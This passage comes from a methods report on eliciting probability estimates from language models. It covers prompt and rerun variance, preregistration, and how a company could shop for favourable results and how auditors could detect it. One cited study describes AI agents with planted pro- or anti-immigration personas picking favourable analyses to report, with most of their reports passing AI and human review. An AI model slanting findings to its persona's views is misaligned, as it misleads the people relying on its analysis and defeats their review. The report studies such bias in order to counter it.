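If a prompt costs as much as ten runs, the illustrative spreads give R = √(49 × 10/25) = 4.4, or about four runs per prompt. For a gain of 1 point from 20 executions, the company could then use 130 prompts with four runs each, which would cost as much as 1,820 runs. Using 258 prompts with one run each would cost as much as 2,838.

The ratio of prompt cost to run cost may be higher. If someone paid $30 an hour takes two minutes to check a prompt, the check costs $1, as much as about 33 runs at three cents each. The best number of runs per prompt, R, is then about 8. The company would need 109 prompts and spend about $135, compared with $266 for running 258 prompts once each.

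The exact choice of R matters little. When a prompt costs as much as ten runs, the total cost for any R between 3 and 8 is less than 8% above the minimum for the same precision. At R = 1 or R = 20, it is more than 50% above that minimum.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the same formula for coding tests, with test problems in place of prompts. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. In their data, five runs per problem is the best choice when obtaining a problem costs about as much as 88 runs. If problems cost ten times as much as that, using five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than the best choice would. If they cost a tenth as much, it would be 9% wider.

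They also calculate the most that reruns could ever achieve. In the notation used here, unlimited runs of the same prompts divide the variance by at most

1 + σ_S²/σ_P²

For the median model in the study, this ceiling was 1.34, so unlimited reruns would have narrowed the interval by only 14%. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems, so there was little run noise to average out. With the illustrative spreads for the hospital question, the ceiling is 2.96 and unlimited reruns would reduce the standard error by 42%.

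### Protocols in use

Alur and colleagues use ten forecasts per question, which they call a conservative standard. Jajal and colleagues take the median of five forecasts for each merger, to limit the influence of outliers and because Alur and colleagues' results suggest five runs capture most of the benefit. Graham and colleagues average three runs for each simulated survey answer.

These numbers suit the goal of accuracy across many questions. Averaging ten runs removes 90% of the Brier-score loss from run noise. But the shopping gain depends on the standard error, which falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so averaging ten runs still leaves 32% of the gain from rerunning one prompt. The table shows the shopping gain from 20 executions of several protocols, using the illustrative spreads.

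| Protocol | Gain if every execution uses the same prompts (points) | Gain if each execution uses new prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 13.1 | 16.1 |
| Mean of three runs of one prompt | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Mean of five runs of one prompt | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| Mean of ten runs of one prompt | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Five prompts, four runs each | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Twenty prompts, one run each | 2.9 | 3.6 |

A median is noisier than a mean when the answers follow a bell curve. With five runs of the same prompt, using the median instead of the mean raises the gain from 5.8 to 7.0 points. With a run spread of 10.5 points, the gain is still about 6 points after averaging ten runs.

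*The Corroboration Illusion* reports a direct test of a five-run protocol. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, searched for news, summarized it and made five forecasts, and the system reported their median. When the researchers repeated the whole process with different random seeds, the median moved by 6 points on average. If the medians follow a bell curve, their standard error is about 5.3 points, and the lowest of 20 medians would be about 10 points below their average. Part of this variation may come from the search and summary steps. All five forecasts rely on the same summary, so if a poor summary shifts them all, taking their median cannot remove the shift.

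*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested whether running cheaper models ten times each would let them match a better model at ranking business projects. Combining the ten runs had mixed and modest effects. According to the paper, ten runs with a correlation of 0.9 contain about as much information as 1.1 independent runs. With the hospital example's correlation of 0.34, ten runs of one prompt are worth about 2.5 runs of separate prompts.

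The number of runs can affect a comparison. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) scored differently trained versions of a model on 965 questions, using either one forecast or the median of five. The median generally improved accuracy, but it also changed how some versions ranked. Someone who can choose the number of runs after seeing the results therefore has another way to pick a favorable one.

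### When larger designs stop helping

Messing compared the projected cost and precision of 360 designs for the safety benchmark in which language models judge 141 chatbot responses. Compared with one judge, one prompt and one run per response, three judges and three prompts lowered the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with three judges, five prompts and eight runs of each combination, lowered it by only an extra 5% at 120 times the cost.

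If all the answers had been independent, collecting nine times as many would have reduced the standard error by 67%, and 120 times as many by 91%. The full design achieves a much smaller reduction because it mostly adds reruns and adds no judges. Variation between judges contributed the most to the error, and variation between reruns contributed very little.

The same thing would happen with the hospital question if the company stopped adding prompts. Nine runs divided among three prompts give a standard error of 3.7 points. Dividing 120 runs among five prompts would lower it to 2.3, while running 120 prompts once each would lower it to 0.8. Messing's percentages don't apply to a single estimate.

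His test on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU suggests that adding prompts works better than rerunning the same ones. He checked each design's estimate of a model's accuracy against the answer key. Running every question three times with one prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that used the same budget for more questions and then for more prompts. With larger budgets, error stopped falling for a design that asked every available question once, but adding new prompts cut that error roughly in half.

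### Choosing the number of prompts with ReliableEval

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, choose the number of prompts by experiment instead of a variance formula. They designed the method for benchmark scores, and it has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error ε and a probability δ of exceeding it. They suggest ε = 0.01, which is one percentage point, and δ = 0.1.
2. Define the set of acceptable prompt variations, such as paraphrased instructions or different answer formats.
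3. Run a reference model on a large number of random variations (they use 100) and treat the mean and variance of its scores as the true values. Then draw many smaller subsets of those variations and record how far each subset's mean and variance are from the true values. The required number, n*, is the smallest subset size at which the 95th percentile of these errors is no more than ε.
4. Test every model on n* random variations and report the distribution of scores.

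The third step is stricter than the definition because it uses the 95th percentile, which lets only about 5% of subsets miss by more than ε, while the definition allows 10%.

Lior and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks and found that the required number of prompts varied by model and benchmark. On all three benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many prompts as the larger Llama 3.3 70B, so a number that is enough for a cheap model may also be enough for a more expensive one. The study examined only briefly how random sampling affects the result.

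ReliableEval's method can underestimate the number of prompts needed when answers vary as much as stated probabilities do. For the hospital question, with one run per prompt and the illustrative spreads, keeping 95% of averages within 1 point of μ takes about 284 prompts. The method would return about 74, because it compares each subset with the 100 prompts it came from, so the measured error necessarily reaches zero at 100. The average of those 100 prompts has a 95% margin of ±1.7 points, so it cannot be used to verify that a smaller subset's average is within 1 point of μ.

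In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) shows that ignoring this effect led to errors of 13% to 35% in the predicted spread of scores on two real benchmarks where samples used up a large share of the available material. For ReliableEval, the remedy is to use a reference set several times larger than the n* it returns.

The suggested ε is also far too loose for the variance of stated probabilities. A standard deviation of 8.6 points is a variance of 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.01 would be larger than the variance. In this case, only the requirement for the mean would determine n*.

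### Planning from a pilot

*The Dice Roll Method* shows how using a fixed number of runs for every study, though simpler, can fail. Its first version recommended set numbers of runs for auditing the brands that models suggest, but the corrected version withdraws them because they were calculated using synthetic data. The corrected version instead calculates the number of runs from a pilot, as four times the variance between reruns divided by the variance between prompts.

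Across 250 different questions, that rule requires only one or two runs. For five versions of a single question, the published estimate implies about 54 runs, with a 95% interval that starts at about 18 and has no upper limit. The rule is designed to tell prompts apart, so it requires more runs when the prompts produce more similar estimates. Someone who wants a single estimate for one hospital needs the tolerance criterion instead.

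A pilot has to include enough prompts. Qiu tested this on school maths problems drawn from a limited number of templates, which play a similar role to prompts. Scores on a hundred problems from ten templates had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for problems from 100 templates. A pilot with 15 source questions predicted this kind of increase with errors of −11% to +16% in most trials. With six source questions, the errors ranged from −38% to +20%. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough to separate run noise from differences between problems.

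For the hospital question, the whole procedure could look like this, with invented pilot results:

1. **Set the tolerance and K.** The company accepts a gain of 2 points and assumes that nobody could secretly carry out the protocol more than five times.
2. **Run a pilot.** It writes 20 equivalent prompts and runs each three times.
3. **Estimate both spreads.** The variance within prompts averages 49, so σ_S is 7 points. The 20 prompt averages have a variance of 41, of which run noise accounts for 49/3 = 16.3. That leaves 24.7 for σ_P², so σ_P is about 5 points.
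4. **Choose R.** If a prompt costs as much as ten runs, the formula gives 4.5, and the company uses four.
5. **Choose J.** The criterion gives 1.35 × (24.7 + 49/4)/2² = 12.5, so the company needs 13 prompts and 52 runs.
6. **Check the chance error.** The standard error is 1.7 points, so the 95% margin is ±3.3 points. If that is too wide, the company needs more prompts even if it can rule out shopping.

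The company should draw the 13 prompts at random from all the acceptable ones, so that it can't pick the 13 with the lowest average answers in the pilot.

This pilot costs the same as 260 runs, including preparing its prompts, while the final protocol costs the same as 182. Qiu's pilot also cost more than the evaluation it was meant to plan, and Qiu concludes that a pilot is worth its cost only when many evaluations use its results. The company could spread the cost over similar questions about attacks on hospitals if it used the same model and kinds of prompts.

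Even 20 prompts leave σ_P uncertain. In this pilot, its 95% interval runs from about 3 to 8 points, so step 5 could give anywhere from 7 to 29 prompts. An error in R matters less because the cost changes slowly around the best value. However, *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that an allocation calculated from a small pilot can be less efficient than an equal one. A cautious company would use 29 prompts instead of 13. The extra runs would cost less than $2, but someone would have to write and check 16 more prompts.

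## What must be fixed in advance, and how can remaining shopping be detected?

The company can still shop for a low estimate if it settles the protocol's details after seeing some of the answers, however many prompts the protocol has. Registration prevents this by fixing in advance everything that could change the published number. But the company could test prompts privately and register those that gave low answers, which could lower its estimate by 3 to 8 points with the illustrative spreads. The best-tested remedy is to register a protocol now and run it on a model that comes out later. Auditors can also rerun a published protocol, but on a single question they would miss about half of the companies that picked the lowest of 20 results.

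### What a registration has to fix

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a simulated study of anchoring that tried 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and outlier rule. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the opposite effect. The paper therefore proposes a preregistration form for experiments with language models, and *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) offers a similar one. The table adapts both forms to the hospital question.

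| Item | What the company registers | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text of each prompt, or a complete list and the rule for drawing from it | Reword the question or slant a persona after seeing answers |
| Model | The exact version and the dates of the runs | Switch to whichever model gives the lowest answers |
| Settings | Temperature, length limits and access to web search | Try several settings and keep the best |
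| Evidence | The whole briefing, with a fixed order or a rule for shuffling it | Move reassuring facts to wherever they count most |
| Number of runs | The number of prompts and of runs per prompt | Stop as soon as the running average looks low |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | What counts as a valid answer, and how often to retry | Retry or discard inconvenient answers |
| Averaging rule | Mean, median or average log-odds, and any later correction | Choose between 1.0% and 2.9% for the same five answers |
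| Executions | One, with a start date | Repeat the whole protocol and publish the lowest result |

If one of 20 answers is "0.5", the company can move the mean by about 2.5 points by deciding afterwards whether the model meant 50% or 0.5%. Refusals are harder to handle because a model may refuse more often when its reasoning has turned to how the attack would succeed, and dropping those runs would then lower the mean. Thomas and colleagues rerun an invalid answer once with identical settings and exclude it if it is still invalid. They discard a model if more than half of its answers are invalid. Whatever rule it uses, the company should publish the number of refusals along with the estimate.

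A registration also needs protection against later edits. For one study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the researchers deposited their plan with OSF, a public registry, and recorded its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The plan allowed one change of graphics card and driver before the first replication run, and any later change would have ended the series.

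Registrations in other fields often fall short of this. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz cites a review of psychology papers in which the plans often lacked detail and researchers frequently departed from them without saying so. In another review, researchers had not reported every registered hypothesis for about half of the preregistered experiments. A protocol for one probability is easier to specify than a psychology experiment. The company could register the actual program that sends the prompts, reads the answers and calculates the average, which would leave few details open to interpretation.

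### Tuning prompts before registering them

Researchers register a drug trial's plan before any patient has taken the drug, so they can't choose the plan that gives the best result. Thomas and colleagues point out that registration doesn't give the same protection with a language model, because anyone can query the model first. The company could test 100 acceptable prompts, register the five that gave the results it wanted, and then follow its plan exactly.

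How much it gains depends on how it uses the test results. If it divides the 100 prompts into 20 sets of five, the sets' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 5/√5, or 2.2 points, and the lowest of the 20 will be about 1.87 × 2.2 = 4.2 points below μ. It gains far more if it chooses the five lowest prompts individually.

| What the company registers after testing 100 prompts | Gain if it knows each prompt's long-run average (points) | Gain after four test runs per prompt (points) |
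|---|---|---|
| The lowest of 20 sets of five | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| The five lowest prompts | 10.1 | 8.3 |
| The 50 lowest prompts, as a list to draw from | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The gains after four test runs are smaller because some prompts look low only by luck, and that luck does not recur in the registered run. Testing all 100 prompts four times would cost about $12 at three cents a run.

A margin of error calculated from the five lowest prompts would also be too narrow, because their long-run averages would have a standard deviation of only about 2 points, compared with 5 for all acceptable prompts.

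Maziarz calls this kind of practice "pre-hacking" and is mainly concerned with fields where many teams each register a different design. The company and the campaigner could likewise each register a defensible protocol, carry it out honestly, and publish a figure that suits their interests.

Vaccaro proposes requiring researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether the results influenced the plan. Someone who tried fifteen versions of a prompt may have done nothing wrong, but readers need to know the number. If the company disclosed that it had tested 100 prompts and kept the five lowest, a reader could estimate a gain of about 8 points. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie on the form, although a false statement in a dated public record is riskier for them than saying nothing.

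Horton, Filippas and Manning argued in the 2023 version of their paper that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because they remove the main obstacle to trying many versions of an experiment.

### Registering for a model that comes out later

Private tuning is much harder if the model does not exist yet. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers develop a protocol on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

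They tested the idea on two tasks in which there was no real effect to find:

- **Peer reviews.** Models labelled 100 reviews of scientific papers from 2020 as human-written or AI-generated. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the correct share of AI-generated reviews is presumably zero. The researchers counted a false result if a model labelled at least 3% of them "AI".
- **Food diaries.** Models compared 100 pairs of diaries, each kept by one person on consecutive days, and chose the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day was lower in 49% of the pairs. A false result meant choosing the second day at least 53% of the time.

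The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some used a plain prompt with different settings, or put ten items in one prompt. Others used wording that favoured the desired answer, for example by describing the diet programme as promising. Whenever a configuration produced a false result, the researchers checked whether it did so again on the next model that gave valid answers.

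| Test | False results | Number that did not recur on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (85.7%) | 49% to 97% |

The preregistered test covers a subset of the cases in the other two rows, and its interval is calculated here. It began with seven false results from GPT-5.4, the last model released before the researchers registered their plan on 25 March 2026. Grok 4.20, released six days later, reproduced one of them.

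A researcher who chose the configuration strategically would have done only slightly better. Thomas and colleagues simulated registering either the configuration with the highest value on the latest model or the one that had produced false results most often so far. At least 60% of the false results still failed to recur. When they considered each company's models separately, at least half failed to recur, although the numbers were small. The protocol also did not hide real effects. After they resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, a test on the next model detected the difference about as often as a repeat test on the same model.

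#### How much of this was chance?

Some false results may have failed to recur because they were partly luck. Counting the published results shows how often a false result occurred on any model, whatever had happened on the one before:

| Task | False results among all valid tests | False results on the next model, after one on the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 12% | 26% |
| Food diaries | 24% | 27% |

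With the diaries, a false result on one model was therefore almost no guide to the next. Two of the diary configurations used the same prompt at temperature 0 and differed only in top-p. This setting restricts each draw to the most likely words, so it should make no difference when the program always picks the most likely word. Yet none of the five false results recurred with one configuration, while five of seven did with the other.

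A result due to luck would often disappear in a rerun on the same model, so ordinary registration already guards against it. The next-model rule is needed for prompts that reliably shift one model's answers, but the experiment contains less evidence about those. Some effects persist across models. In the diary task, a prompt with a few labelled examples produced a false result on eight of the 17 models that gave valid answers to it.

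#### What it would do for stated probabilities

The experiment used binary labels, and three extra labels in a hundred could count as a false result. For a stated probability, the useful quantity is the correlation r between a prompt's effect on the old model and its effect on the new one. If the effects are equally large on both models, the company keeps on average a fraction r of the tuning gain. With r = 0.5, registering the five lowest of 100 tested prompts would gain about 4 points instead of 8.

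Nobody has measured r for stated probabilities. It could be low for neutral changes, since replacing security experts with superforecasters in the prompt moved GPT-5.1's and Claude Opus 4.1's estimates in opposite directions. It is probably much higher for a request to reassure hospital managers, because the request has the same meaning for any model. Someone still has to check the prompts for slanted instructions.

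The rule for eligible models also matters, because the company could name only the model family whose answers it liked. Opus, for example, gave much higher estimates than GPT-5.1 on some questions. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming several families, with conditions an outsider can check, such as a price limit or a minimum benchmark score. If the company develops language models itself, the rule should exclude its own, because its staff can use them before release.

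The delay is usually short. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days (median 10.3) for the next model in the study. If the protocol had been restricted to Anthropic's models, the gaps between releases would have been 13 to 72 days. Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not have helped, because four of the six models that came out after the registration still produced at least one false result.

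The company could also register 20 protocols privately and publish only the most favourable one. With five prompts and four runs each, this would gain it about 5 points, the same as running one unregistered protocol 20 times with new prompts. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. A regulator could accept only protocols that were public before the run.

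### Taking the choice of prompts away from the company

#### A public draw

A random draw can select the prompts instead of the company. The company publishes a numbered list of 200 acceptable prompts, names a future random event, such as a national lottery draw on a given date, and publishes the formula that turns the winning numbers into a selection of 13 prompts. After the draw, anyone can work out which prompts the company has to run. The list has to be public before the draw, or the company could prepare several lists and reveal the one that gives it the most favorable selection.

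The draw prevents the company from choosing among sets of prompts on the list, but the company can still choose which prompts go on the list. If it writes 400 prompts and lists the 200 that gave the lowest answers, every draw comes from the lower half, and the expected gain is still 3 to 4 points. The list should therefore come from someone else, or from more than one party.

#### Prompts from an opponent

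The company and the campaigner could each write 100 prompts, and the lottery could draw equal numbers from both sides. If the company's prompts produce estimates that are 6 points too low on average and the campaigner's produce estimates that are 6 points too high, the errors cancel. If the campaigner puts in less effort and its estimates are only 2 points too high, the combined average is 2 points too low. An independent referee who hasn't seen any answers could reduce this risk by removing prompts that change the question.

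Opponents are useful partly because they try things a neutral person might not think of. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents survey data and asked whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. The agents' instructions differed only in a short paragraph that described the agent as either pro- or anti-immigration. Each agent tried 100 statistical analyses and chose one to report. Pro-immigration agents tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, and anti-immigration agents tended to report the opposite. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views.

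Part of the gap arose before the agents chose what to report. The pro-immigration agents more often measured recent immigration, which tended to give positive results, while the anti-immigration agents more often measured how many immigrants lived in a country, which tended to give negative ones. Both measures are defensible, and a list of analyses from only one side would have underrepresented the other.

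Reviewers could not reliably detect the selection from the finished reports. Across this question and three others, 86% of the agents' 160 reports passed a review by another AI system. Most of the human reviewers found no major error in 78% of a sample of 40 reports. The hospital prompts pose the same difficulty, because five slightly favourable wordings can each look reasonable.

#### Complete logs

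Vaccaro recommends that researchers archive every input and output. For the hospital question, the log would include all test runs, refusals and abandoned prompts, so a reader could calculate the gain from selection directly. But the log is complete only if the company records everything, and the company could test privately through another account. An independent laboratory could instead run the registered protocol. This would ensure that the protocol is run only once, without relying on the company's records, but it would not reveal earlier tuning.

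#### Reporting every defensible prompt

The company could also publish a result for every defensible prompt instead of a selection. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh call their version of this Prompt Specification Curve Analysis. They list the reasonable options for each part of a prompt, such as the persona, the framing of the question and the number of examples, and combine them with different models and temperatures. They then calculate how much of the variation in the answers comes from each choice.

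They applied it to language models that imitate respondents to the 2024 American National Election Studies, a large political survey. The full set had 2,592 combinations, and the analysis covered six models and three survey questions. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variance and the choice of model 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most.

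The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans had the same direction in 95% of cases on two questions and 83% on the third. But on well-posed questions, the simulated gap was about 1.7 to 2.2 times the gap in the real survey. A result can therefore have the same direction under almost every prompt and still be badly wrong in size, because all the prompts share the error.

Thomas and colleagues object that researchers can still choose which variations count as defensible, and could leave out those with inconvenient answers. Vaccaro proposes registering all the variations and the rule for combining their results before running any of them. For the hospital question, this means running many prompts once each. Publishing the individual answers as well would let readers see whether a few unusual prompts account for the average.

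### Detecting shopping by rerunning the protocol

An auditor who has the registered prompts can repeat the protocol and compare the results with the published figure. If the prompts are fixed and single runs have a standard deviation of 7 points, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of 7/√20, or 1.57 points. If the company carried out the whole protocol 20 times and published the lowest average, the figure would be on average 1.87 × 1.57 = 2.9 points too low.

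The auditor repeats the protocol five times and averages the results. Even if the company was honest, its figure and the auditor's average would differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

1.57 × √(1 + 1/5) = 1.71 points

The expected gap of 2.9 points is therefore only 1.7 standard errors. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest company, the test catches the dishonest one about half the time. With a risk of one in a thousand, the test catches it about 2% of the time. More repetitions hardly help, because they don't reduce the chance error in the company's own figure. Even with unlimited repetitions, the expected gap would be only 1.87 standard errors.

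Shopping is easier to detect across many questions. If the company publishes estimates for 25 questions and picks the lowest of 20 results for each, the gaps tend to point the same way. The average gap is still 2.9 points, but its standard error shrinks to 1.71/√25, or 0.34 points. The average gap is then about 8.5 standard errors, which an honest company could not plausibly produce by chance.

The company can avoid this by shopping for whole reports. It answers all 25 questions 20 times and publishes the set with the lowest average. The signal is then only 1.7 standard errors, the same as for one question. But the gain is also much smaller, about 0.6 points per question instead of 2.9, because chance errors on different questions largely cancel within each report. Requiring the company to publish all its estimates from the same run would therefore reduce the damage, even if nobody could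 detect the remaining shopping.

| What the company does | Average gain per question (points) | Signal for the auditor (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Shops for one question | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Shops separately for each of 25 questions | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Shops for a whole report on 25 questions | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Rerunning the registered prompts can't reveal that the company tuned them beforehand, because the auditor gets the same low answers. The auditor needs to test new wordings of the same question. If five repetitions each use five new prompts with four runs each, a registered set made up of the five lowest of 100 tested prompts would give estimates about 2.8 standard errors lower than the new prompts. The lowest of 20 random sets would be only 1.1 standard errors lower.

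Miao and colleagues formalize this kind of comparison with the m-value. For the hospital question, it would be the probability that a defensible protocol gives a result at least as extreme as the published one, doubled to allow for extreme results in either direction. If the company picked its protocol at random, the m-value would be below 0.05 in 5% of cases. Among analyses reported by 42 human teams that studied immigration and welfare, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, which suggests that some teams reported selectively.

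The m-value is more informative about a group of reports than about one. The lowest of 20 random results has an average m-value of about 0.095, and its m-value is below 0.05 only 40% of the time. Calculating the m-value also requires judging which alternatives are defensible. Miao and colleagues used agents with opposing and neutral beliefs to generate more than 6,000 analyses for about $100, and 4,392 of them passed review. When they repeated the work with agents from another company, 93% of the reports stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

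### When the model has retired or changed

All these checks work only if the auditor can still use the same model. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched biomedical abstracts for the names of specific models. Of 8,931 mentions, 42% involved a model that its developer had withdrawn by publication or would withdraw within two years. For models with a retirement date, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days.

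Models can become unavailable much faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) originally used 15 models and finished its measurements in June 2026. By 17 August, ten of them were no longer available. Incomplete materials can also prevent reproduction. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 69 software engineering studies and found only five with materials suitable for reproduction. Of those five, two could be partly reproduced and none fully.

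A model that its developer updates without renaming is more dangerous for an audit than one that disappears. If an update raised the average answer to the hospital question by 3 points, an honest company's older figure would look like the lowest of 20 results. If the same shift affected all 25 questions, the gap would be almost nine standard errors, and the auditor would seem to have overwhelming evidence against an honest company. An update that lowered the answers by 3 points would hide real shopping.

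The auditor can guard against this with control questions. At the time of the original run, an independent party records the model's answers to similar questions in which the company has no stake. If those answers have also changed by the time of the audit, the model has probably changed. Auditing in the same week as the registered run is simpler still.

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend that researchers report the exact model version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" instead of "GPT-4o". For work that must be repeatable years later, including submissions to regulators, they prefer models that anyone can download, with a copy archived alongside the paper. Archiving keeps a model available for audits, but if the model already exists, the company could privately tune its protocol on it before registering. The company could prevent this by registering its protocol for the next eligible downloadable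 model, then archiving that model when it comes out.
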